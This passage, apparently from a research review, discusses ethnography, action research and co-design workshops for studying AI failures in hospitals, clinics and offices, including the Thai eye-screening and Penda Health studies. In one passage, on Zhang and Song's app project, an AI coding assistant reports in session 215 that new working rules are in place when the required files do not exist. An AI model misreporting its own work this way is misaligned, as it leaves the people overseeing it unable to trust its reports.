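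This doesn't show that a tool has to copy an expert's method. If a biopsy later shows whether a lesion was cancer, people can come to trust the tool because its answers are right, whatever method it uses. The argument is much stronger for bone age or tumour outlines, where no later test can confirm the answer and the experts' procedure is the best assurance available. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that people keep the final decision where knowledge is highly uncertain, and that tools in better-established fields be trained on measures closer to what experts find acceptable in practice.

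The pilots were also an imperfect test of the tools. The developers had checked the mammogram tool against biopsy results and the breast ultrasound tool against pathology or a one-year follow-up, which are stronger evidence than the hospital used. When either tool disagreed with one radiologist at Urbanside, the radiologist may have been wrong. The article describes the pilots through the managers' reactions and doesn't compare the hospital's scores with the developers', so readers can't tell how large the drop was.

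Even so, the managers took three tools further, including the two for which they had the least certain answers. One said their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that "almost anything would be an improvement". They could also tolerate false alarms from the chest tool, because radiologists would still read every case and urgent patients might be seen sooner. The ultrasound tool required a doctor to draw a box round the lesion in two views, which took time, and nobody could say how the hospital would benefit.

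The pilots, which were small local tests, revealed the poor results. The observation showed why they were poor and why that didn't settle the decision. A hospital that looked only at the pilot scores might have rejected a useful triage tool or blamed a model for a disagreement among its own doctors.

### An accurate detector in difficult clinics

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness, so it had good reason to want automated eye screening. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics where the company's detector was to read the photographs first and could return a result in under ten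 minutes.

The researchers visited regularly over eight months and studied the clinics' work before and after the detector arrived. Before it came, nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and usually got an answer one to two weeks later. They sent worrying ones by instant message, hoping for a quicker reply. Most could recognise disease but not grade it. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told Beede and colleagues. Doctors also tended to dismiss the nurses' readings. "They don't believe us," another nurse said. Several hoped the detector would back them up, which an accuracy test would not have revealed.

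The detector's worst practical problem was that it often gave no result. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold, a sensible precaution. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected scan showed no disease.

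Slow connections also caused delays, because the system sent every image to the cloud for processing. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some appointments had to be moved to another day.

The original procedure sent patients whose images were rejected to a specialist at another clinic on a different day. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). A patient without a car could lose a day's wages because of a blurred photograph.

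The team changed this part of the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed to travel had to do so (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The team also observed benefits. Nurses could act on a positive result at once, and one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own became, in Beede's word, "unstoppable" with the tool.

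These findings have limitations. The researchers worked for the company that made the detector, so nurses may have softened their criticism, or complained more in the hope of getting problems fixed. The nurses' belief that many rejected scans were healthy was also unconfirmed. In the 2019 study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists examine a sample of images on which the algorithm and local graders disagreed about quality. The specialists agreed with the algorithm 71 percent of the time. Those images came from an earlier dataset, but the result suggests that many of the rejected scans really were too poor to read.

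Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the fieldwork came too late, and that researchers would have known about the lighting and the connections if they had studied the clinics before building the system. This is persuasive for anything a visitor could notice in a day, but less so for the effects of the rejection rule. Those effects depended on how often the detector rejected images and what nurses did next, and researchers could at best have guessed at either by observing the clinics without the detector.

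### How both results can be true

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) soon reported much better results from a large trial, which covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The dates suggest this was the accuracy study that ran alongside Beede's visits. The system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4 percent of those cases, while the retina specialists who checked its readings caught 84.8 percent. The system and the specialists were about equally good at clearing patients without such disease.

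The two results are about different things. The trial compared the system's readings with those of an expert panel, so a correct reading would count even if the patient waited four hours for it or couldn't afford to see the specialist afterwards. The trial sent 31.5 percent of its patients for further care because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight, so even an accurate system can refer nearly a third of the people it screens. A specialist also checked every image in the trial for safety, which a clinic wouldn't do if it adopted such a system to save specialists' time.

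Accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. The 2019 study reported an AUC of 0.987, but only on images that both the algorithm and the local grader could grade. It excluded the other 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15 percent, and acknowledged that this may have inflated the results. If a system gives a verdict on 80 of 100 patients and is right about 76 of them, its accuracy is 95 percent on the patients it judged, but 24 of the 100 leave without a correct answer.

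The algorithm's developers had already seen part of the problem with unreadable images before observers saw it in use. The 2019 paper proposed studying whether immediate feedback on image quality would lead camera operators to retake pictures. Observers learned only from the visits that nurses did retake them, in the same poor light and with a queue outside.

Yuan and Lee (2022) discuss the trial in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with it. They accept that the system detects disease well but call its wider advantages "implied but unproven". They point out that more screening helps little if patients can't then get treatment, and that slow connections and camera problems had no tested solution.

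By 2026, automated eye screening was established but unevenly adopted. A review that year in Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, counts three systems cleared by US regulators. Singapore uses an automated system nationally, and Scotland has had automated triage since 2011, but most national and regional programmes haven't widely adopted the technology. The review supports using the systems for a first reading, with people checking the cases they flag.

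Some of the worries from the Thai clinics now look less serious. In an English test on more than 200,000 routine screening visits, eight commercial systems caught between 95.8 and 99.5 percent of the most advanced cases, compared with 96.4 percent for human graders. In a randomised trial with young people, everyone offered an AI eye test at their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye-care provider completed an eye test. Distance made every rejected image a heavy burden in Thailand, but it is also the best argument for testing people on the spot.

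But the choice of system still matters a lot. In the English test, the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 percent of patients who had no visible disease. The best system would take 77 percent of visits off the human graders' workload, and the worst 26 percent. For the Thai trial, the magazine reports that between 8 and 39 percent of images were rejected for poor quality. A clinic near the top of that range would have a very different experience from one near the bottom, and a single average would hide the difference.

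### Knowledge shut out at the design stage

The Thai nurses' complaints were about a finished system, but Bhardwaj and Faraj arrived at the Canadian hospital while developers were still defining what scheduling involved. The system was meant to reduce wasted operating-room time by predicting how long each operation would take, estimating the risk of overruns and applying a series of priority rules. While shadowing the clerks, the researchers identified four recurring moments in the work, none of which fits that description of scheduling very well.

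The first comes when a surgeon's request arrives. Clerks decipher the surgeon's shorthand, collect information that the form doesn't cover, and look for signs that the patient isn't ready, such as a recent cancellation or a note from the team that prepares patients for surgery. The system has no field for this judgement. The second is anticipating how surgeons behave. Clerks know which surgeons habitually overbook, which finish early, and which insist on a particular order of cases, and they build the day around these habits so that one late operation doesn't delay all the others.

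The hospital is a major trauma centre, so emergencies regularly force it to cancel planned operations. When rebooking, the clerks consider whether a patient can easily come back or has travelled a long way or arranged childcare. The system's rule for "previously cancelled" patients captured only part of this. Clerks also negotiate with the operating-room staff all day as equipment fails or an anaesthetist becomes unavailable, drawing on what they know about the patients and the people involved.

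The developers treated much of this as noise. They set out to replace discretion with consistency and transparency, and involved no clerks or nurses in the design. They relied on surgeons even for the list of factors that affect an operation's length.

Even the people in the room disagreed about priorities. Administrators wanted to reduce waiting times, a visible problem in the region, while clinicians worried about urgency. The clerks' daily compromises had hidden this conflict until everybody had to state their rule for the project. An associate director at the hospital described the job bluntly: "Every day, I'm deciding" which patient will have surgery and which will have it cancelled. Software that ranks patients makes the same decision, using a formula that someone had to choose.

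The miscoded operations caused a different problem from the doubtful labels at Urbanside, because an operation can be timed, whereas nobody at Urbanside could say for certain where a tumour ended. The Canadian records, with their convenient codes and missing preparation times, were unreliable because people had made them for other purposes, before anyone thought of training a model. The hospital could fix this by agreeing on when to start timing and recording procedures separately from equipment, but no similar fix would make radiologists agree on where a tumour ends.

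Bhardwaj and Faraj call the overall result epistemic foreclosure, meaning that early design choices shut out some knowledge of the work before anyone has considered whether it matters. These choices build on one another. If the first version has no place for a patient's travel, nobody collects data on travel, later versions can't learn from it, and an evaluation based on the same data won't show the loss. The timing of fieldwork therefore matters. A clerk who objects to a data field in the first month can get it changed fairly easily, but changing it is much harder after the hospital has built its reports around the system.

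The study establishes that the surgeons' account of the clerks' job was wrong in several specific ways, and that the developers had based the system on it. It doesn't show that the system would have produced worse schedules. It followed the tool's development and did not compare schedules with and without it, so the harm to patients is a prediction. The study also presents the clerks' discretion favourably. A clerk who makes allowances for hardship may do more for patients who explain their troubles well than for those who don't think to mention them, and a surgeon's reputation for overrunning may be out of date. The administrators' wish for consistent rules was a reasonable response to such risks, and 82 hours of shadowing can't establish whether discretion or rules would treat patients more fairly.

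### What a newer model would change

The Urbanside and Thai studies examined image classifiers from around 2019, each built for one narrow task, and regulation kept the Urbanside models frozen after approval. Much better models have probably made some of the findings obsolete. A current model shouldn't mistake the scalp for a tumour. The ultrasound tool couldn't take the patient's history into account because it received only two cropped images. A system that can take in earlier scans and clinical notes could avoid this problem if the hospital connects it to them.

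Other findings would still hold after almost any improvement to the model. Radiologists would still use different atlases for bone age, patients would still live far from a specialist, and the surgeon would still enter a convenient code.

A better model might read some of the rejected images, and better lighting would make others readable, but no model can recover what the camera failed to record. Uploads were slow because of the clinics' internet connections and the decision to process images in the cloud. Running the model on a computer in the clinic would remove that delay, even if the model became no more accurate. A system that always gave an answer, instead of rejecting bad images as the Thai detector did, would spare patients the trip but give some of them a false result that neither they nor the nurse would notice.

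A harder objection is that these studies cover two hospitals and 11 clinics, which nobody chose as a representative sample. They can't show what share of hospitals miscode operations, or how many clinics have poor lighting. Ethnography explains how a failure comes about, and that explanation can apply elsewhere if the same conditions hold. Any organisation that trains a model on records its staff keep for another purpose should check whether staff distort the records to suit that purpose, even if it has nothing else in common with a Canadian hospital.

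A study of a different task in another country adds some support, because it found much the same problems with records and workflow. For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues observed work at a UK hospital and interviewed 15 clinical staff about software that checks on X-rays whether a feeding tube has gone into the stomach or, dangerously, the lungs. Published models already did this very well, with an AUC of up to 0.98. But the researchers found that the way staff documented cases affected how developers could label the data, and that the tool's benefits and risks changed with who used it and at what point in the work.

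However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers in this field have read the same books, including Suchman's, and expect to find a gap between plans and practice. A study in which the software fitted smoothly into the work would also be less interesting, and might never be published. The best remedy is to count how often the problems occur. Once Beede's team knew that rejected images were a problem, anyone with the system's records could work out how often they occurred at each site. Fieldwork is a good way to find out what to count, and a handful of sites is enough for that.

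### Following generative AI around the office

Generative AI makes this kind of observation harder. Everyone in a Thai clinic could see the camera and the queue, but a chatbot conversation takes place in a private window, often in a tool the worker has adopted without asking anyone. *Configuration Work*, published in 2025, finds that some organisations discourage certain uses, and that workers respond by underreporting their use and keeping quiet about the more problematic cases. A researcher who shadows such a worker may see them use AI more carefully than usual, or not at all.

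Asking people has the same weakness. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) compares eleven teams in a software organisation by how often they reported using AI, what they knew of the rules and how they described their work. It asked people about a recent, concrete task, which is better than asking about their habits, but it does not claim to have observed anyone. Its figures are evidence of what people were willing to report, and differences between teams may partly reflect how safe each team felt.

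The important decisions are also smaller and more frequent than in the hospital studies. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, observes that workers have to judge when an output is good enough to reuse, when to pass a problem on, and when to switch tools or go back to other sources. It predicts that phones, local languages and local knowledge will affect how workers check outputs. For example, a shop assistant might ask a colleague whether a drafted message sounds right in the customers' own language. Neither the chatbot's records nor a benchmark of the draft would capture that check.

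Workers can also be the ethnographers. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) is an insider's account of the invisible labour that keeps a workplace AI system functioning. An employee knows about workarounds that colleagues would hide from a visitor, but also has a stake in office politics and can't easily write as a neutral observer.

*Configuration Work* (2025) recruits workers as "co-inquirers" instead, usually for six to eight months. They review and annotate their own conversation histories, compare different models' answers to identical prompts, and draw diagrams of how they pursued a particular goal. Between these exercises they meet to analyse the material. This gives researchers access to conversations that shadowing would miss, though the workers still choose what to bring. The method also deliberately disrupts the work to make the role of AI easier to see. Someone who has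 spent months annotating their own prompts will probably write them differently, so researchers can't treat the findings as evidence of ordinary use.

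## Action research: changing the work and studying what happens

Ethnographers mostly try not to disturb the work they study, while action researchers change it on purpose, partly because some failures appear only after people have adapted to a tool. A clinician may read every alert in the first week and dismiss them unread by the sixth. A change can also test an explanation. If staff think an AI assistant makes mistakes because it has too many rules to follow, they can cut half the rules. If the mistakes continue, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

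*Written by AI, Managed by AI* (Zhang and Song, 2026) describes a fix whose failure was informative. Over about a month and 391 sessions, Zhang rebuilt an app with AI assistants that wrote all the code. The assistants gave tasks and rules code labels such as "TD-01", and the labels multiplied. Once, an assistant used TD-01 with the wrong meaning, and the mistake spread to 13 places. In session 215, an assistant reported that a new set of working rules was in place, but Zhang searched the project's files and found that the structure the rules required did not exist.

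Zhang had already tried to simplify the project some 75 sessions earlier by cutting its specifications from about 1,100 lines to 480, but serious errors continued, including the one in session 215. Zhang and Song concluded that the length of the rules mattered less than the mix of current decisions, old discussions and abandoned plans that the assistants were reading. The second fix put only the current state in one file, which was overwritten after each task, and kept past decisions in a separate log that the assistants read only when they needed it. Recorded cases of the failure fell from nine to none, and Zhang's corrections fell from 0.79 to 0.53 per session.

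The failed fix is fairly good evidence that cutting rules was not enough. The successful fix is harder to interpret, because it also replaced many code labels with plain language and shortened the assistants' instructions. At about the same time, the project had moved from design into intensive development, so the assistants were doing different work too.

### One cycle in a chain of clinics

A much larger example comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a quality improvement study, but it closely followed the five stages of an action research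 cycle.

Penda diagnosed the problem by studying the first version, which it introduced in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. Penda's quality team tracked use and audited 100 cases, comparing the notes before and after the AI's response. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The team decided that the tool needed to fit into the visit and give feedback without clinicians having to request it.

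In the planning stage, the quality team wrote a specification and acceptance criteria for a version that would check notes automatically. A green tick would mean no concerns, a yellow bell would offer optional advice, and a red pop-up would require the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The team first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that this was too late, because clinicians had already explained the next steps and were uncomfortable taking them back. The team therefore ran the check whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. It added the green tick because clinicians would otherwise wait in case an alert was coming.

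On 30 January 2025, Penda's leadership gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. Penda staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that responses came too slowly to help when many people used the system at once, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers reworked the code and brought the average response time under three seconds.

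Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so speed alone could not help them. Penda changed how they worked by coaching them to type their notes during the visit.

The team evaluated the tool mainly by tracking the share of visits "left in red", where the last check in at least one category still showed a serious concern. After a month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts than among those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good, so bad advice was an unlikely explanation. Clinicians might have missed the alerts, clicked through without reading them, or disagreed. Penda appointed respected colleagues to coach others and showed clinicians their own rates and rankings. The share left in red fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed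 at about 40 percent in the comparison group.

Korom and colleagues concluded from the cycle that a capable model had to be combined with a design that suited the visit and active support for its users. Clinicians contributed through surveys, online discussions and ratings of individual responses, and they could overrule any alert. But Penda's managers decided what to build, whom to give it to and how to measure success, so the clinicians were closer to advisers than co-investigators. The rankings were also a form of individual measurement, which the Örebro railway workers had tried to rule out.

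### What changed between the early and later phases

The rollout covered nearly 40,000 patient visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda treated the first month as an induction period and 1 March to 18 April as the main study. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult.

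| Type of error | Reduction in the induction period | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions, and errors remained common. The published figures imply that treatment errors in the main period fell from about 57 percent of visits to just under 50 percent, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent.

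Korom and colleagues take the stronger later results as evidence for active support. That is plausible, especially given the fall in ignored alerts, but coaching was one of several changes. The tool had also become faster, Penda had revised its instructions to the model, and clinicians had more practice. The estimates are also imprecise. For treatment, the range of plausible reductions was −3 to 11 percent in the induction period and 7 to 18 percent in the main period, so the ranges overlap. The benefit for choosing tests was, if anything, smaller in the main period.

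In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements and red alerts were not reliably visible. A benchmark that graded the model's advice would have marked it correct and missed the possibility that the clinician never saw it.

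Clinicians also adapted to the tool. The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent among those who saw the alerts, but barely changed in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since clinicians seemed to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Some may instead have learned to write notes that passed the software's checks. Their notes grew longer, and the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5 percent when GPT-4.1 graded the visits, compared with 12.7 percent when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that writing for one language model may have earned clinicians better grades from another.

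The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down, so better notes could make care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere when Penda had given them inappropriate medicines, perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

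### Probes, pilots and diagnoses

Studies often put AI into a workplace without completing an action research cycle. A technology probe is a simple working tool that researchers introduce for a short time to see how people respond. A pilot is a small trial, usually to help an organisation decide whether to go further. Either can begin a cycle, but often ends before anyone changes the tool or the work and checks the result.

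In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues had four social workers in South Korea try a probe called Care Fish, an AI note-taker for home visits to older people, for two weeks. It saved them effort by picking up information they had missed in interviews. They caught its errors when they re-entered its notes into their existing record system. A developer would naturally want to save time by sending the notes straight to the record, but that would also remove the step in which social workers noticed mistakes.

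Other effects were harder to correct. The social workers began to weigh their own observations against the recording and the AI's citations, which they had come to treat as somewhat authoritative. They and their clients also spoke differently when they expected to be recorded. The notes help determine who is eligible for support, so a client who is too embarrassed to mention a problem on tape may end up with an incomplete case even if the transcript is accurate. Interviews with British social workers about similar note-takers cover more people, but Joung and colleagues introduced the tool themselves and could follow its use from the start.

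Two weeks with four people is enough to discover such effects, but not to learn whether they last. Clients might forget about the recorder after a few visits. Social workers might trust the notes more as errors become familiar or less frequent, and then check them less. A full action research cycle could test a remedy, such as asking workers to write down their own impressions before they see the AI's version.

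At Westermo, a maker of network equipment, engineers tested software that uses AI to explain why overnight product tests have failed. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had six practitioners rate reports on two real failures and discuss them for about 80 minutes. They liked being directed to relevant logs, but warned that a plausible wrong answer could keep steering an investigation after they had set the report aside. If the AI called something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there." This is a useful hypothesis about over-reliance, but the practitioners were judging finished reports, and the study did not follow them through investigations with the tool. The next step would be to use the tool on new failures and record where engineers looked first.

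*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) covers an even earlier stage. The researchers spent six weeks on a project with a European energy company, including four weeks working directly with its staff. They held 16 group interviews with 15 employees from nine parts of the business. In the third week they analysed what they had heard, and in the fourth they went back to fill gaps and check their interpretations. They listed 41 possible uses of AI and produced two demonstrations, one that drafted replies to customers' emails and one that searched internal documents.

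The most useful finding for preventing failures was the gap between what employees wanted and what the company could support. Forecasting was among the needs employees raised most often, but the researchers ranked it fifth of six categories because the company's historical data were scattered across systems. Reports and document search came first because the material already existed and employees could review the results. If the company had started with forecasting because employees wanted it, it might have blamed the model for problems caused by the scattered data.

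But the company had not put either demonstration into regular use when the study ended, so there were no effects to evaluate. Sami and colleagues completed the diagnosis and part of the planning in the action research cycle. They recorded only half the interviews and relied on notes for the rest, and the company representative who arranged access also belonged to the research team. They acknowledge both limitations and claim only that the approach is feasible.

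The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, worked with eight anonymous employers, including a bank, a law firm and a hospital trust planning an HR chatbot. The institute's *'A People Challenge, Not a Tech One'* (2026) presents the first findings from this action research. Employers that excluded staff from decisions reported low uptake and poor returns. The institute also linked weak governance and poor communication to "shadow AI", the use of tools without the employer's approval. Another recurring problem was an "efficiency trap", in which AI speeds up individual tasks but the larger volume of output adds to people's workloads and stress.

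These are failures of the organisation, the level that benchmarks cover least. However, the overview does not report uptake before and after a particular change, so it is hard to tell whether involving staff improved adoption or whether better-run employers both involved staff and had higher adoption. Those figures are especially important because IFOW already favoured a people-centred approach. The bank had a measurement problem too. One of its leaders said the supplier had promised a 20 percent gain in productivity, but the bank had "no way to measure it".

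### When the people who build the fix also judge it

The main objection to action research is that researchers want their own fix to work. They also choose what to record, decide which events count as failures and know when the change took place. In Zhang and Song's project, Zhang owned the software, designed the fix and evaluated it. AI assistants wrote the whole paper under Zhang's direction. Zhang and Song disclose all this and accept that they cannot eliminate confirmation bias. Their safeguards include preserved session records, searches of the actual files and a published method for counting corrections.

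Researchers can reduce the risk by stating their criteria before making the change. Zhang and Song appear to have done this only in part. Counting lines in a file leaves little room for interpretation, but they defined the failure from incidents in one project and then counted cases of it in the same project's records. It would be a much better test if someone else applied the definition to a new project.

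Repeated cycles protect against a lucky result, though the same person may still judge every round. Zhang and Song deserve credit for reporting that the first fix failed, but the failure also makes their preferred second fix look better, so reporting it was not entirely against their interest. They would have learned more by reversing the second fix for a while or using it on only some of the work.

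Comparison groups help separate the effects of a fix from other changes over time. Penda had one inside each clinic, so differences between neighbourhoods and their patients mattered less. But colleagues in the same clinic can influence each other. One clinician in the AI group said that better notes had a "ripple effect" on people without the tool. Using separate clinics for comparison would limit this, but then differences in staff or patients could be mistaken for effects of the AI.

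Outside evaluators address the conflict most directly, and their findings at Penda differed from those of its own team. The team found no harmful advice in its audit of 100 cases from the first version. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was still using that version, and the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 percent). If that rate had also applied to the audited cases, the chance of finding none would have been below one in a thousand. The two reviews covered different cases, and the advice may have changed between them, but part of the explanation is probably that the reviewers differed in what they considered harmful.

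The second version was later tested in a randomised trial, in which other people collected the data and judged the results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, sets out the protocol and analysis plan. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians judged notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI.

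The senior author, Bilal Mateen, calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Mateen estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial also started four days after Penda's rollout ended, so some clinicians in the new comparison group had probably used AI Consult before and may have kept habits they learned from it.

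The trial's findings on the quality of notes and the lack of a clear benefit to patients largely matched those of Penda's own study. This suggests that an organisation can evaluate its own fix reasonably well if it uses a comparison group and physicians who don't know which group they are rating. The two studies differed more on the safety of the advice, which Penda's quality team had judged itself. In the trial, the panel considered 42 of 1,000 red-alert responses at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, although it attributed no serious harm to the tool.

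Even these evaluators were not completely independent of Penda. Several of its staff co-wrote both outside studies, and two held stock options in the company. OpenAI funded the earlier rollout study, helped analyse it and selected its physician raters. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in the analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool.

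A completely independent team that came only to measure results might have found that clinicians ignored the AI, but not why. Penda's staff found the slow responses because they could follow clinicians into every clinic, and they could fix the code because they controlled the system. It makes sense for insiders to look for causes and try out changes, and for people with less at stake to judge whether those changes worked.

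### How thin the record is

Very little action research on AI failures has been published. Of the four 2026 studies in this section that called for or resembled action research, only Zhang and Song report a second fix with results, and their workplace was one person and a set of AI assistants. Penda's study has far better measurements, but it was designed to improve care with a particular product, and clinicians did not share control of the research. Together, the studies give good examples of how failures arise and how people can investigate them, but they cannot show how common the failures are or whether a repair that worked in one place would work in another.

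The effort involved is probably one reason for the shortage. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg (2026), in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them*, followed a US health organisation and a legal company for two years as their experts helped develop AI for discharge summaries and legal research. The experts had to fit the experiments around already demanding jobs, and this extra work, which is easily overlooked, can make a project fail. A second cycle takes more time from the same people, often just when the organisation thinks the tool is finished.

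## Co-design workshops: professionals define good and bad AI performance

A co-design workshop usually takes between an hour and two days of people's time, much less than action research. The professionals taking part can also question what should be tested. This can give them more say than the physicians behind *HealthBench* had, since OpenAI had already decided what kind of test those physicians were writing.

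Workshop organisers rarely get a second chance to see something they missed, while fieldworkers may see it on a later day. A workshop's results therefore depend a lot on who comes, what participants see first and how they talk to each other.

### How organisers build a workshop

Whether a workshop finds a failure can depend on who is recruited. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public primary schools on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi. They showed every group the same outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a picture of an ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Pineapple plantations played a part in Hawaiʻi's colonisation, and most participants found the puzzle offensive, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. The teachers in that workshop had never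 heard of the stamp, so they could not tell that the picture was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in the fourth workshop rejected the picture and predicted that teachers new to the islands would use it "without thinking twice".

Workshops also tend to attract people who are interested in AI. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026) describes a two-day summit for 61 American maths educators. The organisers chose them from more than 300 applicants to get a variety of schools, roles and attitudes to AI, but 74 percent still placed themselves on the two lowest points of a five-point scale of scepticism about AI.

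Organisers have to give participants enough shared vocabulary to take part, and this priming steers them. The Hawaiʻi workshops opened with a talk on the uses and biases of generative AI. The facilitators then showed three examples of AI output, all involving Hawaiian history or life, though they did not tell anyone to concentrate on culture. In two of the workshops, a later drawing exercise asked directly what kinds of cultural misrepresentation a teacher would worry about. The workshops are therefore good evidence of the forms cultural errors take, but weaker evidence of how much those errors worry teachers compared with other problems, such as cheating.

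Many organisers ask participants to write alone before they talk, so that the first confident speaker doesn't set the agenda. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals wrote one idea per sticky note before any discussion.

Group work can turn a vague complaint into a criterion. At the teachers' summit, one man had asked ChatGPT for a word problem about unfair wages in Mexico and objected that it had invented the figures. "But most math problems are made up," a colleague replied. The first man answered that real data on men's and women's wages exist. Another teacher suggested asking ChatGPT for its sources, which helped a little. He then settled on a more exact demand that anyone can check a tool against: it should give its sources without repeated requests.

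What participants make in a workshop also affects what they notice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had participants build paper mock-ups of a screen for checking grades given by AI. To build a mock-up, people have to decide what to show, such as a confidence score or the words in an answer that earned the points, rather than just ask for transparency. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, in *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, gave care practitioners printed cards describing known problems with machine learning and asked them to place each card on a chart of likelihood and severity. Arguing over where a card belonged revealed differences that a vote would have hidden. One participant suspected that some people were judging severity in terms of the project's success and others in terms of the organisation's reputation.

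In the synthesis, usually done after the workshop, researchers group the notes into themes. In Geneva, three researchers sorted 275 statements into 74 categories and then ten themes. Participants seldom do this sorting. A rare but serious failure can be lost at this stage. The three people who coded the Hawaiʻi material describe themselves as cultural outsiders, though two Native Hawaiian co-authors could comment on the themes.

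| Workshops | Participants | Starting point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 23 journalism practitioners | Six uses of AI and six values | Ideas for tests, then an evaluation "cookbook" |
| Demszky and colleagues | 61 maths educators | Personal values and a trial of ChatGPT | 211 criteria from 55 teachers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 22 teachers | Real AI outputs about Hawaiʻi | Designs for auditing tools |
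| Faas and colleagues | 12 people with grading experience | 82 answers graded by AI | Mock-ups of a checking screen |
| Reinmund and colleagues | 26 care practitioners | Eleven cards describing problems | Ranked problems and, at one site, plans |
| Bjelogrlic and colleagues | 20 to 29 people per session | Open questions | 20 transparency indicators and rated solutions |

### A day with 23 journalism practitioners

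The workshop that came closest to producing a benchmark was about news. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) invited people who had used or built generative AI tools for journalism. Of the 23 participants, 17 had more than five years' experience in the field, but only three had "reporter" in their job title. The others included engineers, editors, strategists and five academics, and only one participant came from local media. The group was well suited to designing a test, but less suited to finding out how AI might mislead a reporter who rarely uses it.

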